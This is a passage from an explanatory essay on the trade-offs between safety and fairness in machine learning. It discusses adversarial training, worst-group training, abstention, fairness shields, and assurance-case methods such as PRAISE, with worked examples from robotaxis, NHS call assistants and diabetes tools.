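The most dependable method randomly alters the training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, so that the model trains on more varied examples. It wasn't designed to improve fairness. Both groups did better on six of the seven datasets, and on the seventh one group improved while the other stayed the same. Most of the gains were under two points. The gap between the groups widened slightly on five datasets because the better-off group gained more. A developer who judged models only by that gap would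 have rejected the method on those datasets, even though it made neither group worse off.

### Training against attacks

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to fool a model, often too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training prepares a model for such attacks. For each training image, the software searches for the small alteration that most increases the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. It then trains the model on the altered image. In symbols, the developer looks for the model $f$ that minimises

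$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ is the correct answer, $\delta$ is the alteration, $\epsilon$ is the largest alteration allowed and $L$ is the loss.

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed that this protects some kinds of image much better than others. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs split equally among ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The table gives error rates for the two hardest kinds and the two easiest.

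| Error rate | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Normal images, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Attacked images, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked images, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

Adversarial training made the model much worse at recognising normal pictures of cats, and it still misclassified most attacked ones. For cars, the training lowered accuracy on normal images by about four percentage points and removed two-thirds of the errors under attack. It clearly protected against attacks better for cars than for cats. How the two compare on normal images depends partly on the measure, because the error rate there roughly tripled for both.

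Xu and colleagues explain the effect with a mathematical model of two classes, one of which varies more than the other. Suppose a system tells pedestrians from bollards by a single score. Bollards score −2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Pedestrians score +2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, because people vary more than bollards do. The scores in each class follow a bell curve, and the two classes are equally common. On normal images, a cut-off of about −0.34 gives the fewest errors. If an attacker can push every score one unit in the wrong direction, the best cut-off moves to about +0.24, closer to the pedestrian average.

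| | Ordinary cut-off | Cut-off chosen for attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed, normal images | 12% | 19% |
| Bollards taken for pedestrians, normal images | 5% | 1% |
| Pedestrians missed, under attack | 25% | 35% |
| Bollards taken for pedestrians, under attack | 25% | 11% |
| Average error under attack | 25% | 23% |

With the new cut-off, the system is more robust on average because it makes far fewer mistakes about bollards, but it misses more pedestrians, even under attack. The more dangerous system would therefore score higher on a robustness test that reports only the average.

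A second study from the same year, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), found differences between classes across many datasets, model designs and training settings. It attributes these differences partly to shared features, which make classes easy for a model to confuse. Giving the weaker classes more weight in training reduced the differences but lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

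Xu and colleagues later proposed a training method that limits how far any class's error may exceed the average. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that this method lowered performance on the better classes, reintroducing some levelling down. The paper's own method instead adjusts the strength of the simulated attack for each class, and its reported accuracy on the worst class was 5% to 10% higher than with competing methods.

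The problem remains unsolved. *GF-Score* (2026) notes that accuracy under attack can differ by more than 30 points between classes, and it cites attempts from 2025 and 2026 to fix this. It also observes that these fixes all change how developers train a model, so they do not help a hospital that has bought a finished one. The paper's method measures the differences between classes in an existing model without retraining or attacking it.

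All these results concern types of object, not groups of people. Xu and colleagues suggest that a face-recognition system could likewise protect some ethnic groups less than others, which is plausible if the system already recognises those groups less accurately. But an assessor would have to test this by measuring errors under attack separately for each group.

### Training for the worst-off group

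Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the training data, so a small group has little influence. Worst-group training chooses the parameters that minimise the largest average loss of any group:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The best-known version is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) adapted it for large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

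Their algorithm gives each group a weight and raises it when the model does badly on that group. Suppose adults and children both start with a weight of 0.5, and the algorithm picks a picture of a child on which the model's loss is 2. With a step size of 0.1, it multiplies the children's weight by $e^{0.1 \times 2}$, which gives 0.61. It then rescales the two weights to add up to 1, leaving 0.55 for children and 0.45 for adults. Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on this picture, scaling the adjustment by 0.55. As long as the model does worse on children, their weight tends to keep rising, which gives their pictures more influence on the model.

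Sagawa and colleagues tested this on three tasks in which a model can learn a misleading shortcut. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Most blond people in the photographs were women, and blond men made up less than 1% of the training images. Another was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where most waterbirds appeared in front of water. The third was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, where a model can rely too heavily on words such as "never".

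| Accuracy | Average, ordinary training | Average, worst-group training | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Birds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Sentences | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy rose by 11 to 41 points for the worst-off groups but fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points on average. This is usually a good trade for safety, but a pedestrian detector that lost two points on average would miss about 200 more people in every 10,000.

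The method didn't work reliably until Sagawa and colleagues made it harder for the model to memorise its training data, either by stopping training early or by penalising large parameter values. When they trained the hair-colour model fully with the usual settings, it classified every training image correctly, so no group had a loss left to reduce. On new images, its accuracy in the worst group was only 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. Zietlow and colleagues later described the same problem in other fairness methods.

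Even then, the model tended to fit small groups too closely. In the bird task, accuracy in the smallest group, which had 56 training images, was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest group. Adding a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group, gave small groups more weight in training. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

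Tan and colleagues got much weaker results. Worst-group training lowered performance for both groups on five of the seven datasets, compared with their well-tuned ordinary model. Part of the difference probably comes from how the groups were defined. Tan and colleagues compared whole groups, such as women and men, while Sagawa and colleagues also divided people by the correct answer and so could single out blond men. Tan and colleagues also suspect that misleading shortcuts are easier to correct than the subtler differences between real social groups.

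Whether a bias mitigation method works can depend on which groups it uses. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex didn't help. Other researchers later found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and heart-monitor wires, and that the model was using these as signs of disease. When they balanced the test images for drains and wires, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

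Alloula and colleagues tested up to 15 ways of dividing the same data into groups, training 306 models on four datasets. Some divisions helped a great deal, but others gave worse results than ordinary training. The researchers conclude that a performance gap between two groups is not enough reason to use those groups in training. A pedestrian detector may be a similar case. If it misses children mainly because they look small, grouping the training images by the size of the figure might help children more than grouping them by age.

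Worst-group training needs a group label for every training example, but developers often don't know the groups, and EU law limits the use of some of the relevant data, such as ethnic origin. If developers guess the labels, some will be wrong. Sagawa and colleagues found some evidence that their method tolerates imperfect groups, but Alloula and colleagues cite studies in which label errors undermined the fairness guarantee.

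The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a different problem, caused by wrong labels in the training data. Suppose annotators have marked many dustbins as children. The loss for "children" then stays high however good the model is, so the algorithm keeps giving that group more weight. The model may end up memorising the mistakes, which would make the car brake for dustbins.

### Leaving the hard cases to a person

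After training, developers can also have a system abstain, which means it decides only when it is confident and passes other cases to a person. *Uncertainty-aware predictive modeling for fair data-driven decisions* argues that a fair model has to measure its own uncertainty, and that people whom it can't classify confidently should get a safe alternative to an automatic decision. Abstaining also makes sense for safety when there is time to wait for a person, but there isn't when a car is about to hit somebody.

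Suppose the system that ranks emergency calls passes a call to a human dispatcher whenever its confidence is low, with these invented results.

| | Fluent callers | Callers with limited language skills |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors if the system decides every call | 261 (2.9%) | 103 (10.3%) |
| Calls it passes to a dispatcher | 450 (5%) | 300 (30%) |
| Errors in the calls it still decides | 171 (2.0%) | 28 (4.0%) |

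The system's errors fall from 364 to 199, and the gap between the groups' error rates falls from 7.4 points to 2. But callers with limited language skills are now six times as likely as other callers to wait for a dispatcher. They make 10% of all calls and 40% of the calls in the queue. If the wait is four minutes, some of them may die waiting, and the system's error count won't include those deaths. The dispatcher may not understand them well either.

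Abstaining can also widen the error gap. It relies on the model being less confident when it is wrong, but a model that has learned a misleading shortcut is often confidently wrong about the people the shortcut doesn't fit. Suppose such a model classifies 100 people from a small group and gets 60 right, but is confident in only 20 of the correct decisions and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. If it decides only when confident, its accuracy in this group drops from 60% to 50%. In a larger group, it gets 90 of 100 right and is confident in 80 of the correct decisions but only 2 of the 10 wrong ones, so its accuracy there rises from 90% to about 98%.

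*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that letting a model abstain can magnify disparities across groups, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstaining is therefore not a neutral safeguard. A survey, *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), reports that a model's accuracy when it decides every case strongly indicates how unequal it will become when it abstains. The remedy it reports is to make the model more equal with group DRO before letting it abstain.

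Another remedy is to control the errors in each group directly. Sydney Business Insights' *Fairness control for risky artificial intelligence decision making* describes a method called FASI, which works with any model. It lets the model decide only where the rate of wrong decisions stays under control in every group, and refers everyone else to a person. Bradley Rava, one of its developers, says it isn't right for every situation. In the emergency call example, the system would probably have to pass on even more than 30% of the second group's calls to bring their error rate down from 4% to 2%. This would make error rates more equal but waiting times less equal. An operator should therefore limit each group's waiting time as well as its errors.

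### Monitors that overrule the system

A shield is a separate program that watches a system's decisions and replaces those that would break a rule. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) presents shields for safety and for fairness. The safety shields prevented simulated cars from taking actions that could lead to a collision. The fairness shields watch a series of decisions, such as a month of loan applications, and change some so that the difference between groups is within a limit by the end. They choose the changes with the lowest expected cost.

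A fairness shield can level down too. Suppose a robotaxi company's acceptance rates for ride requests from two districts must differ by at most 10 percentage points after 100 requests from each. After 95 requests from each, it has accepted 90 from the rich district and 76 from the poor one. Even if the shield accepts all five remaining requests from the poor district, it has to refuse four of the remaining five from the rich one. A shield that plans ahead can avoid this by accepting more requests from the poor district earlier in the day. The company could also configure the shield never to refuse rides, but then the company must have enough cars.

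If a system has both a safety shield and a fairness shield, one must take priority when they conflict. For example, the fairness shield might send a car to a street where the safety shield prevents it from stopping. Most companies would presumably put safety first, but then the fairness shield can no longer guarantee that its limit is met. The company should record each time the safety shield overrides the fairness shield, because many refused pick-ups in one district may mean that the district needs safer stopping places.

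### Which conflicts can developers avoid?

Conflicts that come from the choice of measure are the easiest to remove. Developers have a reason to level down only if the target is the gap between groups. If the requirement limits each group's errors instead, a developer gains nothing by letting the system miss more adults. Such a limit also allows improvements that help everybody but help the better-off group slightly more.

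Poor data cause many of the other conflicts. The typical sign is that a model does well on a group's training examples but badly on new ones, as with the blond men. More varied examples, corrected labels or a better sensor can then improve both safety and fairness. Better lighting might also improve both, since the detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed women noticeably more often than men at night.

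Some conflicts are mathematical and would remain even with perfect data. For example, several measures of fairness can't all be satisfied when base rates differ between groups. The bollard example is another case, because its figures already assume complete knowledge of how the scores vary. Adding a second source of information, such as radar, could reduce the conflict by separating people from bollards more clearly, but choosing a better cut-off could not remove it. A conflict can also remain because capacity is limited, as in a hospital that can't do more scans.

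A real system can have all three kinds at once. The developer of the pedestrian detector can replace the gap requirement with a limit for each group and collect more pictures of children. After that, detecting more children means accepting more false alarms, and people in the car behind bear part of the risk from those false alarms.

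## How can one assurance case cover both?

One assurance case can cover both safety and fairness if its top claim depends on both and the claims below it set separate limits for each. Researchers have published several templates for such cases, but most of their worked examples are illustrative rather than complete.

### Three ways to structure the argument

Suppose a robotaxi company plans a service around a city's main railway station. Its cars fail to detect wheelchair users more often than people on foot. They also have no ramps, so wheelchair users can't ride in them. The company has to decide where these two facts belong in its assurance case.

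The company could write separate cases. The safety case argues that the cars are acceptably safe in city traffic, and the fairness case argues that the service doesn't discriminate. Specialists can write each case with its own limits, and the regulators for road safety and for equality can each review the one they understand. The missing ramps clearly belong in the fairness case, but the detection failures belong in both, so each team may assume the other will handle them.

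Cross-references reduce that danger. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a widely used way to diagram assurance cases, has a symbol called an "away goal" for a claim argued in another part of the case. The safety team could use it to cite the error rates for each group from the fairness case. But neither case contains a claim about safety and fairness together, so the company has nowhere to defend its choice if slower driving would protect wheelchair users but leave a poor district with fewer cars.

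The company could instead list bias as a hazard inside the safety case. The top claim stays the same, and the company adds a claim beneath it that the cars detect wheelchair users reliably enough. The engineers who can fix the detector then have to deal with the problem before launch. This works well for injuries, but an inequality within the tolerable level of risk doesn't undermine any claim. The company can fix this by adding a limit for every group. The ramps still have no place in the case unless the company widens "harm" to include being unable to take a ride.

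Alternatively, safety can be one part of a wider argument about whether the service is acceptable overall, given who gains from it and who bears the risk. This argument can include both facts, so a reader can see that the same people lose out twice. It is also the hardest to judge, because there is no test for "acceptable overall" like the one engineers can use to check that a car causes fewer than ten collisions per million crossings. The benefits could also obscure a poor safety result unless the argument's structure prevents it.

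### PRAISE and its robotaxi example

Porter and colleagues chose the wider argument because they wanted to consider ethical concerns together instead of one at a time. Their template, principles-based ethics assurance (PRAISE), uses four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. A fifth, transparency, supports the others by requiring enough good information to check the claims.

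The top claim is that using the system for a stated purpose, in a stated place, will be ethically acceptable. Porter and colleagues take this to mean that the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". The word "reasonably" matters because somebody will object to almost anything. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, they count an objection as reasonable if the person making it is also looking for terms that others could accept.

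One example is an imaginary robotaxi service that takes passengers from a city's main station to destinations in an area five miles wide. Its assurance case begins with three arguments, about benefits, harms and autonomy.

For the benefits argument, the team lists everybody who might gain: passengers, pedestrians and residents, the workers who build and run the service, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. It classifies each benefit, estimates from evidence how likely it is, and finds out how much it matters to the group that would gain, perhaps by asking them. It also plans how to check that the benefit lasts. Porter and colleagues adopt a rule from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that nobody may trade real risks for hypothetical benefits. Cleaner air, for instance, would count only if there were good evidence to expect it, and somebody would have to keep measuring it.

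The harm argument follows the same steps for hazards, so it can incorporate the company's existing safety work. Besides collisions, the hazards include anxiety, loss of privacy, lost livelihoods, and detection failures caused by unrepresentative training data.

The autonomy argument deals with people's control over what happens to them. The team checks whether the service pressures or deceives anyone, whether people can consent, and whether they can stop a car that malfunctions. It also checks whether the cars respond to what matters to the people affected. A lone passenger at night, for example, might not want the car to pick up a drunken stag party. Porter and colleagues would let a trustworthy regulator consent on behalf of pedestrians, since a company can't ask each one.

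Each argument produces a matrix of results by group. Porter and colleagues describe the three matrices but don't fill them in. The table below combines them, with all entries invented for illustration.

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk of harm | Limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Cheaper and quicker journeys | 1 injury a year | Can't choose who shares the car |
| People on foot | 12 fewer injuries a year than with human drivers | 8 injuries a year | Cameras film them without their consent |
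| Wheelchair users | None, because the cars have no ramps | 4 injuries a year, up from 3 with human drivers | Cameras film them without their consent |
| Taxi drivers | None | 100 drivers lose income | No say in the launch |
| Operator | £5 million profit a year | Legal claims | Not assessed |

The operator's autonomy is not assessed because Porter and colleagues consider autonomy only for people in direct contact with the system or its production.

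The team then turns to the justice argument, which directly supports the top claim. The benefit, harm and autonomy arguments must each succeed separately before the team considers how they balance, and only tolerable risks go into the matrix. In principle, the company can't make up for a dangerous car with cheap fares. This partly addresses Trapp's concern that combining safety with other qualities will dilute it.

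Next, the team looks for problematic roles, in which people bear only risk, take a risk for minimal benefit without compensation, or have their autonomy unduly limited. In the illustration, wheelchair users and taxi drivers bear only risk. Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that deploying the service would be unacceptable if the company could not change that. If the company fitted ramps to its cars and paid for the taxi drivers to retrain, both groups would get some benefit.

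But the service still injures more wheelchair users than human drivers did. A check for groups that bear only risk would no longer reveal this, because wheelchair users can now take rides. Koopman and Widen's limit on risk transfer would reveal it. The company should therefore put such a limit in the harm argument, where a benefit can't offset a violation.

The team also has to check that the service doesn't entrench existing inequality. Porter and colleagues give the example of low-income residents who have to go further to find affordable transport once the robotaxis arrive. The illustrative matrix has no row for these residents, so someone would have to think of them and add one. Porter and colleagues leave open how many groups the matrix should include, and whether future generations or the miners who dig up minerals for the cars' chips should be among them.

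Finally, a team from several disciplines seeks agreement with the people affected or their representatives. They compare their intuitions about the service with ethical principles and with technical, financial and legal facts, and propose changes until everyone can accept the result without an unpalatable compromise. Philosophers call this back-and-forth reasoning reflective equilibrium. Porter and colleagues imagine people agreeing to the service on several conditions. The council must publish air-quality measurements and reconsider the service if air quality falls below an agreed standard. The city must change its streets to protect vulnerable pedestrians, and taxi drivers must receive compensation such as retraining.

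### The Dora trial

In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) tried PRAISE on Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients of England's National Health Service (NHS), most often to check on them after cataract surgery. It asks about symptoms and refers anyone who may have a problem to a clinician. Twelve NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, had commissioned it.

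Some good evidence already supported Dora. In one study, it referred 94% of the patients whom an eye specialist thought needed attention, and cleared 86% of the others. In a review of 1,015 consecutive calls in ordinary use, 742 patients completed the call, and 60% of them no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. The developer, Ufonia, had also used failure mode and effects analysis to look for risks to patients' health and data.

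The 94% (95% confidence interval 85% to 98%) is for all patients together, so it can't show whether Dora works as well for somebody with a strong accent. Over four workshops, a team from the University of York and Ufonia worked through the PRAISE arguments and considered how Dora affected different groups.

They found that Dora can't help people who don't speak English or some people with cognitive impairments, and that its language model may be biased against others. But these patients could still gain if Dora frees clinicians' time. At one site, the average wait for a cataract follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three to four. Counting only the patients who can use Dora would miss this benefit.

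The less expected findings were about clinicians. If Dora handles the routine calls, clinicians may see only difficult cases and burn out sooner, and trainees may get less practice. Clinicians usually can't refuse to use Dora because the hospital decides whether to use it, but they might still be blamed when Dora makes a mistake. Kaas and colleagues call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They also identified a conflict between control and efficiency. Dora can call 80 patients at once, but only if clinicians give up the ability to step into each call.

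The team found no clearly problematic roles, provided its earlier analysis was right and the limits on autonomy were not excessive. It suggested letting patients choose a human caller, giving them a number to call with concerns, and making clear who is responsible for errors. The study does not report that anybody had adopted these suggestions.

Kaas and colleagues described the results as interim and planned more workshops with a wider range of people. Later results are hard to find. The University of York's undated web page, *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)*, gives the Dora study as its example of PRAISE in use and lists no results after it.

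### A fairness case for a diabetes tool

Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) is a method, with free software, for building an assurance case about any ethical goal. In *Fair by design*, Kaas and colleagues use it to build a stand-alone fairness case. Their example is a tool that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high risk of developing high blood pressure, for instance within six months.

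The top claim is that the tool is fair. The next claim down is that it doesn't discriminate against patients, followed by the claim that it doesn't discriminate against marginalised groups of patients. Developers often check fairness only once, when the model is nearly ready for release. Kaas and colleagues want claims and evidence from its whole life, which they divide into design, development and deployment.

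In the design phase, the evidence might include meeting records that show who took part in planning the tool. It should also cover how the developers chose 42,000 of their initial 476,000 records for training and testing. The fairness case would need to show that this selection did not leave out or misrepresent particular groups.

In the development phase, the developers filled gaps in the records, for example by replacing a patient's missing body mass index (BMI) with the average from other patients. Suppose people who rarely see a doctor have more missing values and a higher true BMI than average. The filled-in figure makes them look healthier than they are, so the tool may underestimate their risk. This is unfair, and also dangerous if a doctor delays their treatment.

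The developers judged the models by accuracy and Cohen's kappa, two standard measures that came with their software. Cohen's kappa adjusts accuracy for agreement that would occur by chance. Neither measure shows whether the tool works worse for one group. Kaas and colleagues want the developers to justify choosing these measures, though they don't consider standard measures unfair in themselves.

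The deployment phase raises fairness to clinicians, because a hospital might expect them to watch for errors in the tool as well as treat patients. The case would have to explain why that is a fair use of their time, perhaps because they give up other duties, and show that they can monitor the tool reliably.

Kaas and colleagues present this as an incomplete illustration. It shows an advantage of a separate fairness case, which can cover clinicians' workload. A safety case would probably leave that out unless the workload endangered patients. The missing BMI values show the weakness of keeping the cases apart, because the fairness team may discover a problem that the safety team also needs to know about.

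### Planning and updating the evidence

Evidence about fairness goes out of date when a developer retrains a model or sells it in a new country. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) proposes a way to keep it current. First, people with different expertise agree on the claims they need to support and the evidence each claim requires. Software then collects that evidence from documents that many developers already keep, such as "model cards" and "data cards", which describe a model's performance and its data. It also logs fairness tests, so that the documents can be updated with new results.

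The method has been demonstrated on a language model that labels financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Investors use such labels to decide where to invest, so a model that misreads news from poorer countries could steer investment away from them. One claim in the assurance case is that the model is fair and accurate across regions.

Sabuncuoglu and colleagues tested the model on Indian financial news, with 8,987 examples of each label. Its accuracy was 57%, compared with 88% on the data its developers had used. Guessing would have been right about 33% of the time. But standard fairness tests found no significant difference between groups.

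They also examined a single news item in which car sales had collapsed by 97% in a month. The model labelled it positive, with 100% confidence. They replaced "Europe" with "Asia" and "Africa" to test whether the region mattered, and the label stayed positive. When they removed a sentence that mentioned 1.68 million new cars, the label changed to negative. The large number seemed to have caused the error, so they classed it as a reliability problem rather than a fairness problem.

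That seems right for this one item, but the drop in accuracy is harder to classify. If the model really is much more accurate on European news than on Indian news, the claim about regions is false, whatever caused the individual errors. The two accuracy figures don't prove this, because they come from different datasets, and people may have labelled the news differently.

They recorded the car-sales error in the fairness log and flagged it in the project's risk register for other teams to consider. This approach would also suit a robotaxi company that keeps two separate cases.

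### Fairness as one entry in a list of risks

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts fairness directly into a safety case. It provides reusable templates developed from a review of 112 studies. One template is for tasks without a known right answer, where a developer can only compare the new system with the old one. The example, from the team at the Australian research agency CSIRO, is a government process for scoring bids for contracts. Two people used to score each bid, and a pilot replaced one of them with the language model GPT-4o.

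The template defines the change in risk as

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{AI+human}} - R_{\text{human+human}}$$

where $R$ is a vector, or ordered list of numbers, with an entry for each kind of risk. The nine entries are performance, reliability, safety, security, fairness, privacy, compliance, cost and resilience. The top claim is that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one.

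The evidence in the example is much narrower than that claim. On 200 synthetic bids, scores were inconsistent 2.8% of the time with the AI and 3.0% of the time without it, both below the chosen limit of 5%. If each bid counts once, the difference is less than one bid. Lee and colleagues say they also measured fairness, but the result they give is for consistency. Scores can be consistent and still unfair, for example if the AI and the human reviewer both mark down small firms.

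Keeping safety and fairness as separate entries, rather than combining them into one score, lets a reader see if either gets worse. The developer still needs a rule for what to do when that happens. Suppose, using invented scores where lower is better, that a new system reduces the safety risk from 4 to 2 but raises the fairness risk from 5 to 6. If no entry may get worse, the system fails. If the developer adds the entries, the total falls from 9 to 8 and the system passes. In a related template for systems with several limits, Lee and colleagues ask developers to state in advance how they will combine the measures and to justify which limits take priority. This at least stops developers from picking a rule because it gives the answer they want.

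A single fairness entry also doesn't show who is worse off. As with the comparisons with human drivers, existing unfairness can count as acceptable under the template, such as a bidding process that has always favoured large firms. Adding the PRAISE check for entrenched inequality would help.

### Objections to ethics assurance cases

Some harms in these cases, such as anxiety, loss of privacy and discrimination, have no agreed tolerable level equivalent to HSE's limit on the risk of death. Porter and colleagues call the lack of defined measures their model's main practical limitation. They propose recording the uncertainty in the matrices so that people can consider it when seeking agreement. The Dora team adds that even good measures would not provide a common scale for comparing, say, a patient's convenience with a clinician's legal risk.

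This is a strong objection to treating a completed assurance case as proof that a system is acceptable, but a weaker one to writing the case, because a company that launches a robotaxi service has to weigh the same harms and benefits anyway, usually without explaining how. The measurable parts of the case should still have firm limits, such as a minimum detection rate for every group.

Confirmation bias is a danger because the people who write an assurance case usually want the product to go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the term "paper safety" for cases that have become bureaucratic exercises in approving a decision already made. The paper is about safety cases for the most advanced AI models, but a broad ethical claim may be even more vulnerable to this bias, since it is easier to find some evidence that a service is "acceptable" than to find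 evidence that it causes fewer than ten collisions per million crossings.

Feakins and colleagues respond that developers should gather evidence about risks from the start of development until they retire the system, and use it to shape the design, rather than only test a finished product and then argue for its release. This would help, but the developer would still choose most of the evidence. In the Dora study, three of the six authors worked for Ufonia. The study concludes that Dora is safe and that patients like its convenience, though it also records several doubts about Dora's effects on clinicians. The conclusion would be more convincing if a reviewer with no stake in the product had been assigned to look for evidence against the claims.

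Powerful parties could also dominate the search for agreement. For example, an operator can send lawyers and economists to every meeting, but a taxi driver would lose a day's pay to attend one. Porter and colleagues say that if the operator gets its way at others' expense, those people could reasonably reject the decision, so the top claim would be false. To prevent such dominance, they recommend proper representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on terms that everyone could accept. They considered asking participants to imagine that they don't know which group they belong to, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, but thought this less realistic.

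These safeguards depend on who chooses the representatives and who pays the ethicist, and Porter and colleagues don't settle either question. An ethicist whom the council appoints would be easier to trust than one on the operator's payroll. The Dora team had not yet tested the safeguards properly and planned to bring in patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators only in later workshops.

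The time required is another problem. The Dora team needed four workshops for one product, before it consulted more widely. The work also continues after release. Lee and colleagues warn that a constantly changing system can produce more evidence than a team can handle, and that the tools for updating arguments automatically are not yet good enough. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs expertise and could overload people with information, but say that templates and existing documents reduce the manual work. This saves developers time, but patients or taxi drivers must still take the time to give the views the case needs. A full PRAISE case is therefore easiest to justify for systems that could injure or exclude many people.

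The most important gap is in the evidence that such cases improve outcomes. Porter and colleagues would count the approach as a success if teams can complete a case in practice, discover problems that other methods miss, and make changes that distribute the effects more fairly. In the longer term, success would also mean that people welcome these systems more and adopt them more widely. This last sign is doubtful, because people may welcome an unfair system without knowing it is unfair.

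The Dora study provides some support for the first two signs. The team worked through the arguments and reported that using PRAISE revealed issues that people might otherwise have overlooked. But no second team examined Dora by another method, so it is hard to tell how much of this benefit came from PRAISE and how much from spending four workshops on the subject. The other examples give even less evidence about outcomes. The diabetes case is an illustration, the news example is a demonstration by the method's developers, and the bidding example uses synthetic bids.

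A better test would take a set of similar projects, use the method on some of them, and compare injuries and access between groups after release. That would require developers to keep collecting results once their systems are in use. At most one in ten of the 112 studies Lee and colleagues reviewed linked the claims in a safety case to such monitoring.
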